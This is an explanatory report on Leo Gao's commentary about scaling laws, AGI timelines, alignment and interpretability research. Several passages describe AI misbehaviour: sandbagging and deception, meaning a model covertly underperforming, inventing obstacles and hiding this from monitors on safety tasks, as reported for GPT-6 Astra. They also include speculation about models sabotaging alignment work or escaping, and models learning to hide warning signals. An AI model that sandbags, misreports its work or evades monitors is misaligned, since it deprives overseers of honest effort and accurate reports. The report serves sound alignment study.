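# Leo Gao's public commentary on AI progress as @nabla_theta

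## Leo Gao, the @nabla_theta account and the early posts on scaling

Leo Gao is an AI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open language models, and joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on alignment. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @nabla_theta about language models, the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of keeping powerful AI under control. The handle spells out ∇θ, the notation for the slope used in training to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does.

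Many of the posts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gao uses the term to mean AI that does any intellectual task as well as the best humans, especially the tasks needed to build better AI. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. Interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying the activity inside it.

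Gao's views on scaling come from working on it himself. The paper *EleutherAI* (2022) dates the group to July 2020 and gives its first goal as a public replication of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had announced that year and kept on its own servers. EleutherAI (2021), a jokey history of the group's first year, traces the idea to a chat server where Connor Leahy, another co-founder, posted about a paper that almost made training at that size look possible. Gao, who went by "bmk", replied "this but unironically".

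*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of English text that EleutherAI assembled to train language models. The text came from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, computer code and the Enron emails. Gao also helped build GPT-Neo, and EleutherAI released versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on 21 March 2021. He co-wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which presented a 20-billion-parameter model that was, to its makers' knowledge, the largest of its type with public weights. He also worked on the Evaluation Harness, software that runs different models through the same tests. EleutherAI describes it as the standard tool for measuring open models.

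At OpenAI, Gao studied reward overoptimization, which happens when a model is trained so hard to raise an imperfect score of human approval that people start to like its answers less. He also worked on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a small number of features that people can try to interpret. A later project produced sparse models, in which most connection weights are zero and the remaining connections are easier to trace.

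### The account and what survives of it

The account mixes jokes, research announcements and arguments. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as leogao, Gao wrote that Twitter makes being funny "purely a problem of optimizing for funniness" and handles discovery and distribution, while a comedian has a lot more work to do. In *leogao's Shortform*, his running thread of short posts on the forum, he called scrolling Twitter a perversion of the instinct to gather relevant information, since most of what it turns up is useless.

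Some posts appear both on X and in the shortform, which is the better place to follow an argument because readers reply at length and Gao answers them. The shortform covers varied subjects. In one post, Gao tells researchers that a surprising result in their own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug. In another, he describes a conversation he started with a vegan campaigner to learn how it feels to be on the receiving end of advocacy. He also occasionally records his beliefs about AI there, because he thinks it is good to have such records later.

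Few of the X posts from the EleutherAI years are still readable, and some lines survive only as quotations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, for instance, Gao quoted a warning that AI systems will go from failing to understand what people want to understanding it exactly and pursuing their own goals anyway. Gao gave a shortened X link as the source, without an author or date.

For the releases of the Pile and GPT-Neo, this report has to rely on the group's chat messages instead of posts, but the tone is much the same. In April 2021 bmk announced that EleutherAI was rebranding as GooseAI and would prioritize a goose-oriented search engine. Another message compared the work to the Manhattan Project, but with five orders of magnitude less funding, five Soviet Unions, and a bomb for which "atmospheric ignition is the default rather than the unlikely outcome". The joke refers to physicists' worry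 that the first atomic test might set fire to the air.

### The scaling law of 2020

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how poor its predictions are, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling means lowering the loss by using more parameters, data and computing power.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a remarkably regular curve. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, which trains until it stops improving, they fitted

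L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, and 1.93 at 15 billion. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about ten equally likely tokens for the smaller model and about seven for the larger one.

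Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that lowering the loss also takes large increases in computing power. It treats such laws as local fits to data because the slope differs between experimental regimes. The formula cannot hold forever, because it sends the loss toward zero as N grows, while human writing always keeps some unpredictability. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the sizes they tried, but wrote that it must eventually flatten.

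### "Building AGI Using Language Models"

Gao discussed that curve in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay he published on his blog on 17 August 2020. He began by conceding that GPT-3 was not AGI, since it had no memory of past interactions and no goals. But he thought that text, unlike chess or Go, carries information about the whole world, and that a program that predicts text well enough must therefore contain some model of the world.

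The argument depends on the order in which a model learns skills. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every token, so errors in them add the most to the loss and training removes them first. The model next learns to stay on topic, then to be logically consistent. In Gao's rough picture, each stage closes perhaps half of the remaining gap to the theoretical minimum loss, and by the end the model can improve only by learning how people and things behave. A model that reached the minimum, which is the entropy of natural language, would write text that nobody could distinguish from a human's.

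People showing off GPT-3 usually picked the best of several outputs. In a footnote, he estimated how much the model would have to improve to write that well without such selection. If it takes N attempts to get a good passage of L tokens, the model's loss has to fall by about log2(N)/L bits per token. For the best of eight 100-token passages, that is 0.03 bits per token. So a change in loss that looks trivial on a graph could separate mediocre writing from impressive writing.

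The second half of the essay turns this predictor into an agent. The program would prompt the language model to list the actions available in a situation, then to estimate how much of the desired thing each sequence of actions would yield. Gao used paperclips, an old example in AI safety. A tree search, which explores many possible continuations and averages their results, would choose among the actions. The language model would then break the chosen action into smaller steps, keep a summary of events as text, prune that summary when it got too long, and act by writing code or shell commands.

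Much of this plan describes how AI agents now work. They keep notes in text, divide a job into steps, and operate computers through code and commands. The tree search was a less accurate prediction. Developers mostly got capable agents by training language models further, with rewards for completing tasks, and these models usually just propose their next action without a tree search. A reader of the LessWrong version had suggested something similar at the time, that Gao mention verbal feedback as a reward signal for training agents. The same reader doubted that the essay's ideas would work in practice, citing an old joke that theory and practice differ only in practice.

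Gao said his weakest assumption was that larger models would develop better world models. He split it into two questions. The first was whether anyone would build models whose loss came close enough to the entropy of text. He thought this was most likely, and that it was the main lesson of GPT-3. The second was how close the loss would need to come. Nobody knew, and finding out would require evidence from models with one, ten and a hundred trillion parameters. He called the argument a thought experiment, but added that it might be the nearest anyone would come to a "fire alarm for AGI", because there was now a concrete path with a non-negligible chance of working.

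### Two ways the curve could end

Gao got some evidence of his own from the Pile. When he and his co-authors tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on it, they reported "a clear scaling law without diminishing returns", although neither family of models had been trained on it. The phrase means that performance stayed on its trend line up to the largest model. They had to assume the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not published, and they left a more rigorous analysis to others.

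By the following summer Gao was more divided about where scaling would lead. In *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), posted on 2 June 2021, he set out two scenarios and warned that events would probably prove the post wrong within a year. In the weak scenario, the loss departs from the scaling curve, or a model spends its capacity on trivia such as the names of every town on Earth and never learns to reason at an affordable size. In the strong scenario, the loss follows the curve down to its floor. Reasoning would then improve slowly for a long time and quite suddenly at the end, once the model had run out of easier things to learn, and the loss curve would give little warning.

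He leaned toward the strong scenario, partly because people who predicted that neural networks could never do some particular thing had usually been wrong. Another reason was Kaplan and colleagues' finding, which he had not expected, that larger models learn more from each example.

Later events count against the weak scenario, but they are a poor test of the sudden ending because developers stopped relying on next-token prediction alone. Gao had written that a training objective that directly rewarded logical coherence would invalidate his intuition and bring highly capable models sooner. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which later became standard, is close to such an objective.

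The post also shows why someone with these worries was helping to build large models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that an open model would do society more good than harm because it would let more people do safety research. Gao considered whether writing about scaling was dangerous and decided that the GPT-3 paper had already revealed the secret. He worried more about a model that predicted text by tracking correlations between words, without any internal concepts resembling human ones. Its answers would look just as good, but it would fail when the world changed. He proposed training on richer data, including many languages, images and video. He reasoned that as the data became more varied, representing the world behind it would become easier than memorizing each kind separately.

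### Chinchilla

In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that the field had been scaling the wrong way, or at least in the wrong proportions. The advice from Kaplan and colleagues was to spend most of any extra computing power on size: with ten times the budget, make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods fitted the loss as

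L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor that the 2020 formula lacked, and the other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little training.

Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made in training and which engineers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models. A model measured partway through a long run performs worse than one trained on a shorter schedule that ends at that point, so they underestimated what a model could learn from less data. This is partly why their advice favored larger models. Most of their models were also much smaller than the later team's.

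Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing power as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 for each parameter. It beat Gopher across a large range of tests and needed less computing power to run.

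Gao's old group, EleutherAI, had come close to this result without recognizing it. The group recounts that GPT-NeoX-20B's loss was still falling when it reached the end of the Pile, after roughly 300 billion tokens. The team began a second pass through the data and stopped at 400 billion tokens, which happens to be 20 per parameter.

Chinchilla did not contradict Gao's main claim of 2020, since lower loss still went with more capable models. But it weakened his use of parameter count to measure progress. He had expected the evidence to arrive with each tenfold increase in parameters, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter as many. Developers have since moved further from scaling by parameter count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two training tokens per parameter, and describes newer models that deliberately go far past Chinchilla's 20,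 because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run.

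## How close AGI is and how hard alignment will be

In the shortform, Gao describes two main ways AGI could arrive. It might take several more breakthroughs, in which case today's models are a poor guide to what AGI will be like. Or it might only take somewhat more capable versions of systems much like today's. Gao usually assumes that more breakthroughs are needed. He explored the second possibility in a post that he described as mashing "capabilities people's world models" into those of alignment people. The replies refer to GPT-5 as a current model, so the exchange dates from August 2025 or later.

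### Why Gao expected a longer wait

Gao gave reliability as one reason he expected AGI to arrive later than some other people did. A tool that works 90% of the time makes a good demo but is a poor basis for automation, because someone has to keep repairing the failures. If a chatbot makes something up once in ten queries, Gao has to check every answer. Getting to 99% or 99.9% is hard because things break in many different ways.

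Another reason comes from his own work, where he finds that frontier research consists mostly of fixing stupid problems, such as a deadlock in code that runs across many machines or a numerical error halfway through training. He thought an AI that could look up an error message and try fixes until one worked would still be "quite far off" from fully automating such research. A reader agreed that it would be far off in ability but not necessarily in time, since going from no skill to a little can take longer than going from a little to a lot.

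In a post that appears to date from late 2024, Gao gave a 40% chance, a number he said he had made up, that there would someday be an AI winter or other slowdown. The general mood would then shift suddenly from "AGI in 3 years" to "AGI in 50 years". He planned to change his own forecast only moderately if that happened, because he already expected slow, bumpy periods on the way to AGI, which he thought was probably 10 to 15 years away.

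In a follow-up, leogao explained that a "winter/slowdown" in his typology is mainly a shift in mood and might delay AGI by only a few years. He compared it to the dot-com crash, from which Amazon and Google recovered fairly quickly. He was posting partly for the record, because he expected people to claim after a slowdown that everyone in alignment had predicted AGI within three years. One reader replied with a forecast for something like transformative AI, giving it a 50% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2045. Another warned that people who always believe AGI is less than ten years away will never start work that takes fifteen years to produce results.

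Gao also complained that people on LessWrong were not taking the possibility of an AI bubble seriously enough. A bubble would affect how much company stock lab employees should sell. It would also affect how strongly campaigners should tell policymakers that AGI is near, since a crash would make the campaigners look worse than an ordinary forecasting error would. A reader who worked on interpretability replied that it made no difference to their plans, because they were already working about as fast as they could.

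In another exchange, Gao called it "extremely unlikely" that AGI capable of taking over would arrive by 2028. He also grew more doubtful that AI would greatly speed up its own development.

### Whether AI research will speed itself up

In a post from about 2025, Gao wrote that he had become more skeptical of recursive self-improvement, the process in which each AI system helps to build a more capable one. He started from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

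1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, automating a task that takes up 10% of a researcher's time can make research at most 1.11 times faster, even if AI does the task instantly. Gao expected AI to make some tasks 100 times faster and many tasks twice as fast, while being useless for many others. He did not say how large each share would be. If the shares were 10%, 50% and 40%, research would go about 1.5 times faster. He added that the law is a little too pessimistic, because people do more of a task when it becomes faster. A researcher with a fast AI assistant would read far more of the literature.

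He also doubted that full automation would be a sudden turning point. He thought the first AI that could replace a human researcher would probably cost more than the human for the same amount of research. Even once the costs were equal, a lab that already divided its budget well between salaries and computing power would gain little by moving money from one to the other. Hiring is slow and inefficient, so real labs don't divide their budgets perfectly, but Gao did not think this could justify a workforce ten times larger. He also thought better methods might not improve the AI much, and considered GPT-4.5 only slightly better than GPT-4 despite ten times the computing power. One of his biggest uncertainties was whether large numbers of AIs would work together much better than large numbers of people, and this was one reason he still took recursive self-improvement seriously.

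One reader answered with an estimate. At full automation, a lab might run 15,000 AI researchers at 60 times human speed, in place of a human staff worth about 600 top researchers. That is 25 times as many workers, but they get in each other's way, so the reader counted the increase as a factor of 25^0.55, or about 6. Multiplying by the speed gives roughly 350 times as much research labor. Experiments also need computing power, so the reader took the square root, about 19, and settled on algorithmic progress about 15 times as fast as with human researchers. The reader's median estimate was that the first year would bring five years of progress at the current rate.

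The reader called this forecast radically uncertain. It depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that labor and computing power matter equally. If the exponent on labor were 0.3, the same 350-fold increase would speed up progress less than sixfold.

### A chain of successors

Gao worried about alignment long before he took up the no-breakthroughs story. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote, "Misaligned AGI will turn us off before we can turn it off." He also quoted a warning from X there, which implies that a better understanding of human wishes does not make a model safe and may help it deceive people until it is too late to respond.

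He also thought there was a high chance that alignment needed a paradigm shift before anyone could make substantial progress on superhuman systems. He proposed studying how such shifts have happened in the history of science. If they grow out of incremental work, researchers should pick metrics and try to improve them. If incremental work contributes nothing, funders should put most of their money into long shots.

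In an older shortform post, Gao compared capabilities and alignment research to runners in a race. Capabilities research finishes when someone can build an AI powerful enough to threaten human survival, and alignment research has to be able to align such an AI by then. Gao particularly worried that AI would take over most research before capabilities research reached that point. Both fields would then speed up together, and if alignment was behind when this happened, its lag would be "locked in". He said he was not very confident in this model.

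The post on the no-breakthroughs story covers in more detail what happens after AI takes over the research. The hope is that the first AGI builds and aligns its successor, which does the same, and so on up to superintelligence. In a reply, Gao laid this out like a proof by induction. The base case is that the first AI is aligned, and the induction step is that each AI can create and align its successor.

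Gao considers the base case, an aligned first AGI, basically satisfied, or not that hard to satisfy, if that AGI is about as aligned as current models. He expects the induction step, in which each model aligns its successor, to fail at some point because a model will be able to build its successor but not align it.

He put no probabilities on this. If, for example, each handover has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, ten in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. A 90% chance of getting through all ten requires about 99% at each step. If Gao is right that the later handovers are harder, assuming a constant rate overstates the chance of success.

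### Why alignment is harder to check

Gao expects the chain to break because progress on alignment is harder to verify than progress on capabilities. He suggests testing whether an AI is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars. It might cheat by hacking the bank or manipulating the person who checks the account, but cheating on that scale also takes enormous ability. Alignment has no such test, because an aligned AI and one pretending to be aligned can give the same answers, and the pretense gets harder to detect as the AI gets smarter.

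He then qualified this, writing that capabilities are easy to measure in the extreme case but not always from one model to the next. Loss on next-token prediction does not capture everything developers want, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 might even have been a step backwards on that measure. Benchmarks have the opposite problem, since developers optimize for them until a high score no longer means much. Gao wrote that when AI solves all the PhD-level benchmarks, nobody really thinks it is at PhD level.

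Spending a larger share of the computing power on alignment research won't help if nobody can tell which research is good. Gao proposes requiring AI systems to have a property that is stricter than alignment but easier to check. Many safe systems would fail this test, and passing it might be extremely hard, but any AI that passed would be aligned. Extra computing power could then go into meeting the stricter standard. Researchers could also look for a series of weaker versions that are easier to make progress on but give correspondingly less assurance.

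Gao named causal scrubbing and heuristic arguments as possible starting points. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping out activity that should not matter if the explanation is right. Heuristic arguments are an attempt to make rigorous the kind of reasoning that falls short of proof. He also mentioned the program of the researcher known as davidad, who wants mathematical guarantees about what an AI will do. None of these removes human judgment altogether, because even with a proof, someone has to choose the theorem and argue that it means the system is safe. The best available solution is therefore limited by how well human researchers can recognize good alignment research. Gao thought that limit might be well short of solving the problem with certainty.

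### What today's models reveal about later ones

Most of the argument in the thread was about the base case. Gao had written that we would "certainly" be doing pretty well if AI systems were only ever roughly as misaligned as current ones. One commenter objected to "certainly", arguing that what matters is what the AI is really trying to do, and what would happen if it became a million times more capable and ran indefinitely. The commenter expected that if many copies of a more capable model did alignment research, at least a couple would try to subtly sabotage the work or escape.

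Gao replied that current models sometimes lie or flatter but mostly try their best when people ask them to do things. He thought it very unlikely that GPT-5 was already pretending to be aligned so that it could "subtly stab us" during alignment research. He said that fixing its faults was not trivial, and that companies with strong incentives to fix them had not fully succeeded, but he considered this a fundamentally easier kind of problem.

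The commenter then asked whether he meant that an attentive researcher could keep such a model correctable as its capabilities rose. Gao answered "i guess so?", but he questioned the part about rising capabilities, because humans would no longer be involved once they had built and aligned the first AI. From then on, the outcome would depend on how good each model was at aligning the next. For the same reason, he was mostly indifferent to the suggestion that current systems might quickly invent an entirely new kind of AI.

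Another commenter thought Gao was making a fairly weak claim, and distinguished it from two stronger ones that people often draw from the good behavior of current models. In the commenter's view, that behavior may refute a particular theory that predicted serious misalignment by now, but it does not show that superintelligence will behave well. Gao agreed that he was making something like the weaker claim. He would extend it to future models only if AGI is very close and looks like a slightly smarter version of current models.

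On that assumption, Gao argued, developers need to increase capabilities only a little, so it is reasonable to expect "claude++" to be about as aligned as Claude. He thought it would take a strong claim to deny this, namely that AI becomes dangerous at almost exactly the point where it can start improving itself. A commenter compared his argument to a point made by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. More powerful AIs may be more likely to turn on people and would do more damage if they did, but Shlegeris saw no strong argument that both problems should arise at similar levels of capability.

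Gao stressed that he thought the assumption was probably false and still leaned toward believing alignment is hard. But the exercise changed his mind about work on making current models behave well, which he used to dismiss as "not real alignment". If AGI is far off, much of the difficulty comes from having no AGI to run experiments on, but if it is close, today's models are nearly the first in the chain, and ordinary work on them counts as progress on the base case.

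He expected a lot of evidence about the assumption within a year or so. Some of it came in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

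This is close to what the first commenter had predicted, and it counts against Gao's confidence that models mostly try their best. It also fits poorly with the idea that a slightly more capable model will be about as aligned as its predecessor, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. But it is not evidence of a plot to take over, because OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI also said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

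## What interpretability can and cannot do

In his interpretability research, Gao looks for evidence about a model that its answers can't provide. He announced two such projects on X. In June 2024, he and his colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features. In November 2025, they presented the sparse models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes the same activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version called TopK. It takes an activation x, a list of numbers from one point in the model, and computes

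z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then rebuilds the activation x as x̂ from the remaining features, and b_pre is a learned offset. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² and uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is active.

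Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active features with a penalty on their total size, which also shrank the features that stayed on. TopK needs no penalty because researchers set the number of active features, k, directly. In some tests, up to 90% of features died, meaning they stopped activating during training. The team cut this to 7% in the 16-million-feature autoencoder by changing how training started and adding a second objective that trained dead features to reduce the remaining error.

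OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), an announcement Gao co-wrote, shows a feature that is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. It also acknowledges that many features have no clear pattern and that OpenAI had no good way to check an interpretation. In the accompanying paper, Gao and colleagues describe how an explanation can score well even when it is too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an existing method gave a high score to the explanation that it was active on every "stop".

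The autoencoder also loses much of the information GPT-4 uses. When the team replaced the model's activity at one layer with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on the metric that earlier researchers used. That metric compares the reconstruction with wiping out the activity, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

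More features would reduce the error only up to a point. With 32 features active at a time, the team's fitted scaling law implies that the error would level off at about 20% of the error from always guessing the average activation. The team suggested that the activity might contain other kinds of structure, or noise. OpenAI estimated that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

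In a forum comment from 2025 or earlier, Leo Gao wrote that he was "very excited" about adding hierarchy to sparse autoencoders. One version, the matryoshka autoencoder, trains a small set of features to roughly reconstruct the activation on its own, and larger sets to add detail. Gao hoped such constraints would allow more features to be active at once. Without them, a large k (the number of active features) makes reconstruction trivial, because almost any set of features can rebuild the activation. He wanted to see the idea tested on bigger language models.

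Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool, while *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, cautions that not all of their features are interpretable or useful for changing a model.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from one feature to the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make those steps visible by training models with far fewer connections. They trained models with a design like GPT-2's on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other neurons.

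The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task. They removed parts by freezing them at their average value over the training text, and stopped at a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When the team instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance collapsed.

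One circuit with nine connections closes Python strings, which must end with the same kind of quote mark they open with. An early neuron detects quote marks, and a second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

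Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the result passes a threshold. This suggests that the model will make mistakes if an earlier comment contains unmatched brackets, or if the list is so long that the average drops. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, since a wrong one would be unlikely to predict these mistakes.

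These are favorable examples because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each and could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They therefore tried training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activity into that of an existing dense model. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model made the dense model much more likely to use the other kind of quote mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on line endings.

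Gao announced the work in an X thread (linked by the blogger mishka_discord, 2025) and in a forum post with the paper's title, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. There he claimed that the circuits apply across inputs, go down to individual neurons, and are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. He did not claim that the method could explain frontier models, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever pretrain one this way. He mainly hoped to fully interpret a moderate-sized model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how cognition works in general.

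In an *MIT Technology Review* interview that mishka_discord quotes, Gao said this might happen "within a few years". The magazine also reported that the mathematician Elisenda Grigsby was not convinced the technique would scale to larger models with more difficult tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, similarly told leogao on the forum that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

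A later project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questioned the small circuits too. It reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. A pruned model might do a task in a way that the full model does not. Gao and his co-authors had already acknowledged that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because the long-list attack also worked on the full model.

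A circuit found for one task also doesn't show what its parts do in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used language models to test whether individual weights make sense across all the training data, and its title indicates that they do.

### The case for full understanding

Gao's larger goal is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which means fully understanding how neural networks work. He argued for it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a LessWrong post from late 2025 that he described as his personal opinion.

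Gao's first argument is that outside tests give researchers little to go on when two explanations of a model, such as honest work and scheming, predict the same behavior. He compared such tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a few bits of information, and the combined results can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing and exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

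His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who know why an alignment method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Relying on a method only because it seems to work is like fixing software by toggling settings until the problem goes away.

Gao argued that interpretability can make progress without a definition of full understanding, since AGI is also hard to define and capabilities researchers have still made rapid progress with imperfect metrics. Interpretability researchers can test their explanations by replacing a model's real activity with activity simulated from those explanations and measuring how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so there is plenty of room to improve.

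Gao illustrated progress by comparing sparse circuits with a 2022 study of how GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence. The circuit in that study had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Sparse circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao conceded the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

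The next goal would be an interpretable GPT-1, which would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao had earlier opened a market on the prediction site Manifold about whether anyone would fully interpret a GPT-2-level model by around 2028. He wanted the market to show whether people believed in the research direction. He said in the shortform that he would resolve it as yes even if AI assistants did much of the work, and that he would cancel it or resolve it as no if AI killed everyone first. In the 2025 post he called the project a big bet and said it "might not even be possible".

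Gao's emphasis on measurable progress also bears on alignment theory, which tries to work out in advance how to control an AI that does not exist yet. In the shortform he presented two opposite conclusions from the premise that research without feedback is really hard. One is that researchers should look for feedback wherever they can. The other is that they need to learn to work without it, because feedback may be impossible when AI is close to being able to cause a catastrophe.

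A LessWrong commenter took a harder line in about mid-2025, saying they had become more pessimistic about "weird alignment theory". They thought it was doomed, like most theory in machine learning, and had the added handicap that there is no AGI to test it on. The comment resembles Gao's posts in style and position, but nothing confirms that he wrote it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao was more favorable to theories that can be tested on today's networks. He listed singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how models generalize, among the promising directions.

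### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a different conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that over the past year the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would work directly on problems that matter for AGI going well, choosing those that suited its skills, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem. Nanda urged other researchers who shared these goals to do the same. The two camps were on good terms, and Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's post.

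A commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. Looking up one piece at a time would not help, since a complete answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. The commenter also saw no reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only an explanation that is more robust than outside tests. Even that kind of explanation is difficult to get, because some parts of a network compensate when researchers remove others.

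This is a serious objection to the word "fully", but much of Gao's practical case still holds. The commenter liked most of the research and thought many of its directions were more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another commenter added that developers using pragmatic methods often find a warning signal and then optimize against it, which rewards the model for hiding the signal. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

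Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argued in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. People already align corporations and software without fully understanding them, by requiring them to meet specifications and obey rules. Barak suspected that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy, so no description simple enough to understand would be accurate in 99.999% of cases. He thought reliability mattered more for safety. He still thought interpretability could be useful, for example for checking which of two training methods leads to more deception, and he acknowledged that it might turn out to be necessary.

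Barak expected AGI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so he doubted safety methods that show no sign of working on them. Gao expected AGI to be different enough that today's fixes may not last. Barak's comparison with corporations works best when outsiders can tell whether the rules are being followed, but Gao's debugger argument is about cases where they can't. In the GPT-6 Astra case, for example, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the model's covert underperformance. But finding circuits for closing quotes is still very far from explaining such behavior.

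### Whether interpretability speeds up capabilities

Understanding how networks work might also help people build more powerful ones. In the LessWrong thread from about mid-2025, a critic argued that interpretability papers give capabilities researchers useful hunches faster than they bring anyone closer to aligning superintelligence. Some interpretability researchers outside the safety field advertise this benefit in their abstracts. The critic also cited Gao as saying that OpenAI heavily favors work that also increases capabilities.

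The commenter who may have been Gao replied that ambitious interpretability had not been very useful for capabilities so far, because the useful insights come at a different level of abstraction. For example, Chinchilla corrected a mistake in how researchers had budgeted training data. Learning-rate decay came from intuitive arguments in classical optimization. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came from thinking about where hardware was going and how to do as much work as possible in parallel.

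Gao compared using interpretability to advance AI capabilities with trying to improve a country's economy by becoming close friends with a random group of its citizens. The friendships would teach you something, but you would learn more by studying interest rates and tariffs. He thought interpretability might produce real capability gains once it started working, but would probably remain much less efficient than working on capabilities directly.

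The historical examples are good, but they come from a time when interpretability could explain very little. Goodfire's *intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how models learn and to a new way of building AI. If the company succeeds, the level-of-abstraction argument will be much weaker.

A result from November 2026 looked like an early case. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at math without training it. Astra found a fault in the weights that made the model reason in circles, and edited roughly 130,000 of them (0.016%). The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

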